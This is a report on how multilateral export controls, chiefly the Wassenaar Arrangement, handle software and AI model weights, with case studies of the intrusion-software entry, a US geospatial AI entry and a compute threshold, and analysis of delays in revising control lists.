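# What an international body for software export controls would have to do

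## How software export controls work and who coordinates them

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technology out of a country. Governments use these laws mostly to prevent states and groups they distrust from getting weapons or the means to make them. Much of what they control is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Examples include lasers that cut car parts, programs that encrypt banks' messages, and tools that break into telephones. AI models are a recent and awkward addition. The part of a model worth controlling is usually its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

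Each government grants or refuses export permission under its own law, and no international agency has that power. But a refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same program from another country, so exporting states have agreed on common lists of what to control. Someone has to keep the lists current, decide what they cover, allow exceptions and notice when a state stops applying them. National offices do some of this work with help from a small secretariat in Vienna, but no one does the rest.

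### One export, from list to transfer

In an invented case, an Italian company has written a program that gets past a phone's defences and copies its messages, and a police force in another country wants to buy it. Italy, unlike the buyer's country, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 exporting states that agree on which exports to control.

Whether the company needs permission depends first on a control list, an agreed list of items that need an export licence, each described by technical parameters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sorts dual-use items into nine categories, including special materials, electronics, computers and aerospace. The computer category uses the defined term "intrusion software", which means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus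 products, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path of execution so that outside instructions can run. The definition excludes debuggers and copy-protection software.

An entry on the Wassenaar control list does not bind companies until a government or the EU puts it into law. The EU does this for Italy. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) combines the decisions of Wassenaar and several similar groups in one annex that is "directly applicable in all Member States", so the Italian parliament does not have to act. Wassenaar members outside the EU amend their own laws at their own pace.

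The company now has to classify its product by deciding whether any entry on the control list covers it. The UK government's *UK strategic export control lists* (2013) states that exporters are responsible for this and for keeping up with a list that changes about twice a year. Classification should be easy for a phone-hacking tool but is harder for software with many uses. Much of that software is controlled only if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item, and states interpret the phrase more or less strictly, according to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

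A company may need a licence even if no entry on the control list covers its product, because most export-control systems include a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is of concern. According to Brockmann, these controls apply to unlisted software bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and to unlisted software for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Wassenaar's members adopted a common statement on unlisted dual-use items in 2003. A catch-all is useful for software because it can cover programs written after the list was last revised, but it works only if the exporter or the government knows what the buyer intends.

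If the product does need a licence, the company applies to its national authority for permission to make a particular export or a class of exports. In a chapter for the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Wassenaar secretariat says officials may consider the destination, the security situation around it, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use. For a phone-hacking tool, the last two would probably matter most, because the same program can be used to investigate a murder or to spy on journalists.

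Italy alone decides whether to license an export. The founding text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) does not require any member to follow another's refusal. Members must share information, and how much depends on the item. The dual-use list has two annexes, for sensitive and very sensitive items. If Italy refuses to license something in either annex to a buyer outside the group, for reasons relevant to the group's purposes, it must tell the other members within 60 days. For everything else on the list, it reports such refusals in bulk twice a year.

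Another member may then make the sale that Italy turned down, which people in the field call an undercut. If the item is in one of the two annexes, a member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal must notify the other members, again within 60 days. The founding text does not require members to report undercuts for ordinary dual-use items.

### Software, technology and transfers that customs cannot see

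Suppose instead that Italy approves. The company sends the buyer a download link, and the export is complete within minutes, with no physical shipment, customs declaration or border check. How the law treats this transfer depends on its definitions.

Wassenaar's members define software as a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that someone can convert into a form it can execute. They define technology separately, as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", in the form of technical data (blueprints, formulae, manuals) or technical assistance (training, consulting, working knowledge). A program that designs turbine blades is software, while a manual on casting the blades, or an engineer's advice on casting them, is technology. Source code,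 the form in which programmers write a program, can fall under both headings, and members have agreed to leave that choice to national practice.

Model weights do not clearly fit either term. They are numbers that a program uses, so they seem unlike a sequence of instructions. The list of things that count as technical data includes "models", but alongside blueprints and diagrams. SIPRI's Brockmann writes that technical data could "conceivably" include trained AI models, and that many states are unsure how to apply the existing rules to them.

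The lists also contain exclusions, which are rules that exempt a whole class of items from control. The most important one for software applies to anything "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has made it available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. An exception, by contrast, is case-by-case permission to export an item that the list does cover.

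An export with no physical shipment is called an intangible transfer. Wassenaar's members recognise that controls on listed software and technology should apply however the transfer takes place, including by electronic media, fax or telephone, so a download is legally an export. It is harder for customs officers to detect than a physical shipment, because an encrypted file crosses the border mixed in with other traffic. Authorities therefore have to look for evidence afterwards, inside companies, and Brockmann mentions specialised audits that use digital forensics to detect and prove violations. The system relies heavily on exporters knowing the rules and keeping good records of who has access to what.

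Export controls are even harder to apply to remote access. A customer abroad who sends questions to an AI model on a server in the exporter's country receives answers but no copy of the weights. Wording about the "transmission of listed software" probably does not cover this.

The United States has approached a version of the problem by controlling hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. The licence requirement still applies to the physical chips, and the rule obliges data centres and chip exporters to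 investigate who their customers are and who owns them. This indirect approach suggests that the government cannot easily see and control the remote use itself.

### The supplier regimes and their Cold War ancestor

Supplier regimes are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common control lists and apply them through their own laws. Four of them are relevant to this report.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and dual-use goods that could help make nuclear weapons.
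- The Australia Group (2026), with 42 countries and the European Union as participants, covers items that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and the technology behind them.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods, software and technology that could improve a country's military capabilities.

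Wassenaar's secretariat counts a fifth export control regime, the Zangger Committee, which also deals with nuclear exports. All five regimes' control lists can include software, but Wassenaar is the one that covers encryption, intrusion tools and general computing. Most of what follows is about Wassenaar.

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies had restricted sales to communist states since 1950. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes CoCom as having no treaty or charter and a staff of about 30 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and any one of them could veto a change to its control lists. The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's purpose, and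 in November 1993 its members agreed to close it. It closed on 31 March 1994, but the members went on applying its lists nationally until a successor was ready. Russia, once a principal target of the controls, joined the talks on that successor in September 1995.

### How Wassenaar works

The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the suburb of The Hague where negotiators reached agreement in December 1995. Thirty-three states founded it in 1996, and nine have joined since, most recently India in 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996* lists all 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and nearly all of the EU. China and Israel are not members, so a Wassenaar control on a type of software does not bind exporters in either country unless that country's government chooses to copy it. New members need the consent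 of all existing ones.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is founded on a political understanding, the Initial Elements, rather than a treaty. The secretariat describes decisions under the document as "politically binding", and NTI concludes that the group has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. The central commitment is that members "will control all items" on the lists, but they have not all agreed on what the dual-use list is. A footnote in the 2014 version of the document records that Russia and Ukraine view it as a reference list, drawn up to help in selecting goods. France had the same reservation until 2009, when it asked for its name to be removed.

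The Initial Elements plainly require consensus for every Wassenaar decision, so any one member can block it, including a revision to the control lists. NTI's profile states that members, unlike those of CoCom, have no veto over list revisions, but it may be referring to each government's freedom in applying what the group has agreed. The consensus rule has led members to act nationally, as some did on quantum computing in 2024 after the group failed to agree, according to NTI's chronology. In a memorandum on the EU's list, the European Commission (2025) attributed difficulties in reaching agreement to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine, and reported that EU states had accepted further commitments to control additional items.

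The Wassenaar Arrangement works through five bodies. The Plenary, which includes all 42 states, makes the decisions and normally meets once a year, in December. Its chair rotates annually. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records a two-day meeting in Vienna under a Japanese chair, with South Korea taking over for 2026.

Two groups prepare the Plenary's decisions. The General Working Group deals with policy. The Experts Group deals with the lists, and its national specialists argue over parameters and definitions, such as the definition of intrusion software. Both groups can only make recommendations.

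Once a year, the Licensing and Enforcement Officers Meeting brings together the officials who handle applications and pursue violations. They compare practices and go through case studies. The meeting has no mandate to review how a member decided a particular case.

The Secretariat in Vienna hosts meetings, compiles the lists and explains them to outsiders, but it does not rule on what an entry means or check whether members apply it. In *General Debate Statement*, its head, György Molnár (2026), called the lists "a public good", open to any country, member or not, and said the group holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Wassenaar's widest influence may come from this openness, because a state that has never joined can adopt the lists as they stand, and companies then meet the same definitions in one more market.

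Members keep their deliberations secret and treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communication. Although the lists are published in full, outsiders cannot see how often one member undercuts another or how the others respond.

### The jobs a standing body would have

Any group of states that controls software together has to get six things done. For dual-use software the division of labour today is roughly this:

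- Revising the list: the Experts Group drafts changes, the Plenary adopts them by consensus, and governments or the EU turn them into law.
- Interpreting the list: each national authority does this for its own exporters. The members sometimes publish an agreed understanding of a phrase, but no common body rules on whether an entry covers a given program.
- Deciding exceptions: national authorities do this through licences, each at its own discretion, and no other member has to consent.
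- Monitoring: members report to one another on certain transfers and refusals, at least every six months, and the founding text provides for no inspectors to check the reports.
- Settling disputes: nobody has this job. A member with a complaint can ask for information through diplomatic channels or raise the matter at a meeting.
- Enforcing: national authorities pursue companies that break national law. Nobody has the power to penalise a member state that ignores the list.

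## Writing a list entry for software

A list entry should be clear enough that a company's compliance officer and a government licensing officer agree on whether it covers a given program. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) observes that export controls rest on three assumptions: that states can define the items, that they know whom to keep them from, and that they can control the transfers. The drafter has to make the first assumption true, which is harder for software than for most goods. An inspector can measure a milling machine's tolerances, but a program offers much less to measure, and the technique that makes it dangerous often appears in harmless programs too.

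### Wassenaar's selection criteria

The states that were negotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement approved criteria for choosing dual-use items in 1994, and its members amended them in 2004 and 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still carries selection criteria beside the lists of December 2025. The text that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) published begins with military relevance. Items should be "major or key elements" in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. Members should then evaluate them against four further criteria:

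- foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item from states outside the group;
- the ability to control its export effectively;
- the ability to write a clear and objective specification;
- whether another supplier regime already controls it.

The text does not require an item to meet all four criteria, so members can list something that does badly on one. But the criteria still have some effect. In 2023 the US Commerce Department's export-control office removed fluorinated silicone fluids from the American list because Wassenaar had done so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Market research submitted to the group had indicated that, over the previous two decades, non-members had learned to make the fluids or obtained the expertise.

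AI model weights meet the listing criteria only in part. Their military relevance is arguable, since the same model can help design a missile part or prepare a tax return. Under the stricter criteria for Wassenaar's sensitive annex, members should leave out "general commercially applied materials or components", so by analogy a general-purpose model would be hard to include. If left out, it would stay on the ordinary list, where members report refusals only in bulk.

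Whether an entry passes the foreign availability test depends on which models it covers. China is not a member, and Chinese developers have published the weights of capable models for anyone to download, so an entry that covered all capable models would fail immediately. An entry that covered only models better than anything available from non-members could pass, but the drafters would have to revise it whenever those countries caught up.

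Weights are more controllable than they first seem, because a company with a valuable closed model normally sells access to it and keeps the weights on servers it controls. It seldom sends them abroad, and does so deliberately, for instance to install the model in a foreign data centre. A government can watch a few such companies more easily than thousands of sellers of ordinary software. However, nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left, and a control on weights does nothing about remote access or theft.

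The last criterion, overlap with other regimes, is probably no obstacle. A model that helps design pathogens is also a concern for the Australia Group, but a footnote to the criteria allows Wassenaar to control an item that another regime covers if extra coverage is necessary or the regimes' objectives differ. In practice, though, the two regimes could set different limits for the same file.

The last of the four, the specification, is the hardest. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann argues that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. An entry therefore has to specify which models it covers, in words an exporter can apply.

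### Four ways to describe software

Drafters can describe a program by what it does, by the hardware it serves, by a number, or by how well it performs on a test.

| Description | Example | What it catches wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Software that changes another program's normal path of execution | Defensive tools that use the same technique | Harmful programs that reach the same end by another technique |
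| Hardware served | Software specially designed to develop a listed computer | Minor tools written for the listed machine | General-purpose programs that do the same job |
| Measurable parameter | Weights of a model trained with more than a set number of operations | Large models with little military value | Smaller models that developers have trained more efficiently |
| Tested capability | Weights of a model that can find and exploit software flaws in a set test | Models built to find flaws so that owners can fix them | Models that score badly in the test and improve later |

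A functional description is attractive because an engineer can check it by examining the program, without guessing what the buyer intends. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) acknowledges this appeal but argues that the approach fails for software in general. If attackers and defenders use the same technique, a description of the technique cannot distinguish between them.

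A list entry can define software by the hardware it serves, and so rely on the precision of the hardware's own entry. The lists do this throughout, usually with the phrase "specially designed or modified", and it can work for a narrow AI model. Brockmann suggests looking at how the model was developed. A basic learning algorithm has too many applications to count as "required" for a listed item, but training data selected and labelled for a purpose gives evidence of that purpose. A model trained to recognise targets for a particular missile would therefore be fairly easy to classify. A general-purpose model would be harder to classify this way because it serves no particular listed hardware.

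Numerical limits leave less room for argument, but they become outdated. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* (2017) records that the limit in one computer entry rose from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops, a measure of processing speed, and that the limit in a related software entry rose from 8 to 15. Without such increases, controls meant for unusually fast computers would gradually come to cover ordinary ones. A limit on the computation used to train an AI model would also be hard to verify, because a weights file does not normally contain a reliable count of the operations that produced it. A licensing officer would therefore depend on the developer's training records.

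A capability test comes closest to measuring what worries governments. However, its result depends on who runs it, which tools and instructions they give the model, and how many attempts they allow. A developer can also improve a model after the test with a little further training. Exporters could not classify their own products unless members published the test in enough detail for them to run it, but a developer could then train a model to score just under the limit.

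Combining the methods may work better than choosing one. Brockmann proposes entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters to make classification simpler. That would avoid having to define dangerous AI in general, but a general-purpose model that can also recognise faces would still be hard to classify.

### Intrusion software: a functional entry and its repair

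The intrusion-software entry began with a fairly specific target. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018) credits Britain and France with negotiating the new controls in 2013. According to Just Security, an online law and policy forum, the drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware that its parent company marketed to secret police agencies.

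The wording defines intrusion software by how it evades defences and what it then does to data or to a program's path of execution, but does not control that software itself. It requires a licence for equipment or software made specially for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communication with it, and for technology used to develop intrusion software. In the case of the Italian phone-hacking company, the code that runs on the victim's phone would be intrusion software, and the program the police use to install and direct it would be the listed item. This arrangement was apparently meant to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code without a licence.

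Security researchers thought the arrangement failed. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that changing a program's path of execution is an ordinary engineering technique. Their main example was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts other programs as they run so that engineers can patch, monitor or debug them. They also cited BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by altering how the operating system ran.

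These examples are weaker than the paper suggests, because the definition also requires that the software be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat protections, and Detours does not clearly meet that requirement. The argument about automation is stronger. Researchers look for flaws with tools that automatically generate exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Exploits often defeat protections, and a tool that produces them is software for the "generation" of intrusion software. Under the 2013 wording, a researcher could send a colleague an exploit but might need a licence to send the tool that made it.

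The American attempt to adopt the entry gave researchers more reason to worry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposed rule, stated that the entry included penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exports to every country except Canada would have needed a licence. The Bureau proposed a presumption of refusal for products with "zero-day" exploit capabilities, which attack flaws that have no fix yet.

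The Bureau received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), a later rule, sorts the complaints into three groups: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. The US government concluded that it could not fix these problems by redrafting its own rule, so it went back to Wassenaar to ask the other 40 members to accept narrower language. It failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017, with technical advisers from the security industry on its delegation.

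The members made three main changes:

- They replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes more closely what a spyware operator's console does.
- They excluded technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure (telling those responsible about a flaw so that they can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident.
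- They excluded products designed for, and limited to, basic software updates and upgrades.

The revision addressed the most common complaint, that researchers would need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw. It did so partly by taking purpose into account, which the functional definition was meant to avoid. But the members left "generation" in the entry and kept the definition of intrusion software. Hinck notes that legitimate security tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response may still fall under the entry.

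Bratus and colleagues had proposed replacing the definition entirely with one for "exfiltration software", essentially programs designed to send out data they did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This is closer to what makes spyware objectionable, and it would spare most tools that only alter how a program runs. It would miss software that destroys data without sending it anywhere. It could also be hard to apply at the time of export, because the same monitoring program may run with permission in a company and without it on a journalist's phone.

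The EU added intrusion software to its control list in 2015. The United States adopted the revised entry in a rule that took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule included a standing permission for exports to most destinations.

### Satellite imagery: a narrow entry with a time limit

On 6 January 2020 the United States tried a much narrower description. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a licence requirement for all destinations except Canada on certain software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used on images. The software had to be specially designed for training such a network to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of data points in a coordinate system. It also had to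 do all of the following:

1. provide a graphical interface with which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples;
2. normalise the positive samples for scale, colour and rotation, so that a lorry looks much the same whichever way it is facing;
3. train the network on the samples to detect the object;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

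SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, thought this was still too vague. Its *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* points out that the entry did not define "geospatial imagery", "rotational normalization" or several other terms. A broad reading might include software that builds road maps from car cameras, although the government probably meant images from the air or space. The law firm Paul Hastings (2020) read the entry more narrowly, because the phrase "specially designed" limited it to software developed for the listed purpose.

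The four conditions also limited the overreach, but they made the entry easy to avoid. A program had to meet all of them, so the entry did not cover a version that took typed commands and had no graphical interface. It also seems not to have covered a trained network sold without the training software, even though a military buyer might prefer the finished product. Nor did it cover general image-recognition software that was not specially designed for geospatial work. An entry this detailed describes something close to one product, and competitors can design theirs to fall outside it.

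The Bureau used a temporary category for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry. A listing lasts one year. The Bureau may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant supplier regime. Any further extension requires the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security to find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

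The government made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited deliberations in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. The Bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time until 6 January 2023.

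It appears to have lapsed on that date. In June 2026 the table of temporary controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the date the software would lose its special status, and the table had not been amended since January 2022. If Wassenaar had accepted the proposal, the Bureau would presumably have moved the software to a permanent entry. The pandemic explains the first two years of delay but not the outcome of the third. Foreign availability may have weakened the American case, since SPIE had pointed to evidence that countries outside Wassenaar were developing software that might already exceed the entry's parameters.

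### Model weights: an entry nobody enforced

In January 2025, five years after the imagery entry, the United States wrote an entry with a numerical threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration, dealt mainly with advanced chips but also introduced a control on model weights. The entry covered closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer had not published, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that total.

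The control on weights was part of what Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, describes as a three-tier worldwide licensing framework. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the government wanted the framework to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to the best American models to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security conditions.

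The entry was a simpler specification than either of the other two. A developer that kept proper records could work out whether a model was over the limit without interpreting "specially designed" or arguing about what the model was for. However, the limit did not directly measure danger. A very large model trained for a harmless commercial purpose would need a licence, while a smaller one specialised in attacking computer networks would not. Because the entry covered only closed models, a company might also need permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but could publish them to the whole world without any.

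Exporters never had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) made the rule effective on 13 January 2025 but delayed most compliance until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The department said it objected to "burdensome" regulatory requirements, according to Kharon. This objection applied to the whole framework, most of which concerned chips, so the withdrawal is poor evidence about whether a control on weights could have worked.

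The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later examined the announcement and accepted that Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the rule formally. The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, and confirmed that it had never enforced the earlier rule. For 22 months, an exporter reading the regulations would have found a control that officials had mostly been told to ignore.

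### How better training methods erode a compute threshold

If the government had enforced the entry, its number would have become less useful each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations through better data, model designs and training procedures. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the operations.

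Suppose that a certain level of performance takes C operations today, and that better methods halve the requirement every h years. After t years, the same performance takes

C × 2^(−t/h)

operations. It falls to a fixed threshold T after h × log₂(C/T) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of operations needed to match a given model halves every year. If a model was trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the American limit, a competitor can match it with 2 × 10²⁶ after one year and 10²⁶ after two. The older model would then still need a licence, but the competitor's equally capable model would not, because the control applied only above 10²⁶. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points and for a faster rate of improvement.

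| Operations used for the original model | Years until an equal model needs no licence, if the requirement halves every year | The same, if it halves every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Lowering the threshold would only partly solve the problem. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every year, members would have to cut the limit from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years to keep that level under control. The new limit would also cover older models that developers had trained inefficiently with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be weaker than the models the control was meant for. Meanwhile, companies would be using more computing power for ordinary commercial models and would press for a higher limit, as happened with computers.

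Members could set a different limit for each year of training. This would spare older models, but members would have to agree on a rate of improvement that is hard to measure and varies by task. They could also use the operation count only to decide which models to test, and base the control on the results. A small but capable model would still go untested unless something else prompted a test, such as a report from its developer or a government's suspicion.

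## Revising the list on schedule and in an emergency

A list entry that suits this year's software may be wrong within a few years, so states that jointly control software exports need a routine for revising the list. They also need a way to act between revisions, because a dangerous program can appear at any time. CoCom and Wassenaar offer decades of experience with scheduled revisions, but much less guidance for emergencies.

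### From proposal to agreed text

A revision starts when one government decides that an entry is missing, outdated or too broad, drafts new wording and sends it to the other members. Members that dislike the wording can propose their own. Technical specialists examine the competing texts, the members adopt or drop the result, and each government puts any adopted text into its own law.

CoCom had deadlines for most of these steps. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes the timetable for the review under way that year:

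1. Members submitted proposals to add or delete items at least four months before the review began.
2. Any member could answer a proposal with a counterproposal, preferably 45 to 60 days before the review began.
3. The members completed the review in two rounds, working from a draft that contained the changes they had agreed.
4. A member could propose a revision to the draft if one other member supported it. Members could also suggest changes that made the items more consistent.
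5. If the members accepted the draft, the new list took effect after 60 days.

Requiring a second supporter saved time with little downside. A lone member could still veto a change but could not keep rewriting points that everyone else considered settled.

Much of the work took place before the members met. In Washington, groups drawn from several departments asked whether neutral and communist countries could make an item, how easily a buyer could find a substitute, how quickly the item's performance was improving, and whether a buyer could work out the technology by taking the item apart. These are good questions to ask about software too. But the groups tended to dissolve after each review, so the American positions for the next one were sometimes late. A body that controlled software would need permanent staff to avoid such delays.

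CoCom at first reviewed its list every three or four years. It later moved to continuous review, which the *Glossary* in a 1980s study by the US National Academies defines as examining a quarter of the entries each year. A member could also ask for a review of a particular entry within any one-year period. Continuous review spread out the work and ensured that each entry was examined at least about every four years, but an AI entry would need review much more often.

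CoCom made large cuts to its embargo list even though its decisions required unanimity. By one estimate in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, after the Korean War ended and European members pressed for more trade with the East. Item counts are a rough measure, since one entry can cover far more than another. From the mid-1960s the total hardly changed, and the US government reported in 1978 that most revisions updated technical descriptions.

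Wassenaar reviews its control list on an annual cycle. Governments normally submit proposals early in the year, the Experts Group works through them in the spring and autumn, and the Plenary adopts the agreed changes in December. A proposal that is not ready has to wait for another cycle. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

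The December 2025 Plenary made typical revisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement reported that it had updated or clarified entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composite materials. Members removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems because they no longer considered these items militarily significant. All the changes the chair singled out concerned hardware or materials. The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but no outcome seems to have been public by 5 December.

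### A year from agreement to law

The EU and the UK each took about a year to put the last two sets of Wassenaar changes into law.

| Step | Changes agreed in 2024 | Changes agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Plenary ended | 5 December 2024 | 4 December 2025 |
| European Commission adopted or announced the update | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| EU law took effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
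| UK law took effect | 16 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 (due date) |
| Days from Plenary to EU law | 345 | 351 |
| Days from Plenary to UK law | 376 | 362 |

The EU's 2026 dates come from *Check your material master*, a guide by AEB, which sells export-control software. In the UK, the government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November and expected them to take effect on 1 December, according to *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), an official notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted.

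The British and EU updates overlap, though they may not match item by item. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes the British changes to the 2025 reviews by Wassenaar and the Australia Group and to wider international commitments, but does not list the items. The EU update also includes decisions by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). One EU addition, a ceramic composite reinforced with the mineral mullite, probably comes from the Plenary's work on ceramic composites.

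The 2024 changes give a second measure of the British delay. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft. Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025) reports that the British regulations defining such craft took effect on 16 December 2025, more than a year later.

Most of the EU's delay comes before the formal steps. In 2026, 284 of the 351 days had passed by the time the Commission announced its update, although officials had started early. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), an index of EU documents, lists a working paper from January, less than two months after the Plenary, and a revised version from April. National officials met to discuss the update in both months.

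Once the Commission has adopted an update, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have two months to object. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives dates for six earlier list updates, which took between 63 and 91 days from adoption to publication. It also records that on 3 May 2022 the Commission removed Russia from the destinations covered by the EU's general export authorisations and published the change the next day. Removing a country's name is far simpler than rewriting a technical annex, but the example shows that the EU can change its export rules quickly once governments have decided to act.

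Some of the preparation time is hard to avoid. The annex runs to hundreds of pages, and every official language version has legal force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... correcting certain language versions* (2026) corrected mistakes in some of the translations. An emergency procedure would have to issue one short entry at a time rather than the whole annex.

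A single country can skip most of these steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security made its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips effective on the day of publication and gave the public 60 days to comment afterwards. Exporters also had no time to rush out shipments before the control began. Immediate effect would be a greater advantage for software, which a company can send abroad in minutes.

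Open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by less than a year. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

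Suppose the December 2025 Plenary had agreed to control any model that was as good at hacking as the best closed model then on sale. If open-weight models were already six to seven months behind closed ones, one would have reached that level in June or July 2026. EU exporters would not have needed a licence until 20 November. By then, an equivalent model could have been available for foreign buyers to download for four or five months, perhaps from a Chinese developer not bound by Wassenaar's rules. The full delay would be longer, because the entry would have had to be negotiated before December.

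These gaps are averages based on test scores, and an open-weight model that matches a closed one overall may still be worse at the task that worries governments. Leading developers also have stronger, unreleased models, so states that learned about an ability before its release would have longer to act. But an entry that describes what the best public models can do today will probably be out of date before it becomes law. Members would have to describe abilities they expect to see in a year or two, or find a faster procedure.

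### What consensus costs

All of this assumes that the members agree. A simple model shows how quickly the risk of a veto grows with the size of the group. Suppose that each of n members blocks a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The proposal passes only if nobody blocks it, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of Wassenaar's 42 members has a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, the proposal passes 66% of the time. If the chance is 2%, it passes 43% of the time. The table compares consensus with two other rules.

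| Chance that each member objects | Passes by consensus | Passes if one objection is allowed | Passes if two-thirds must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 93% | over 99% |
| 2% | 43% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 37% | over 99% |

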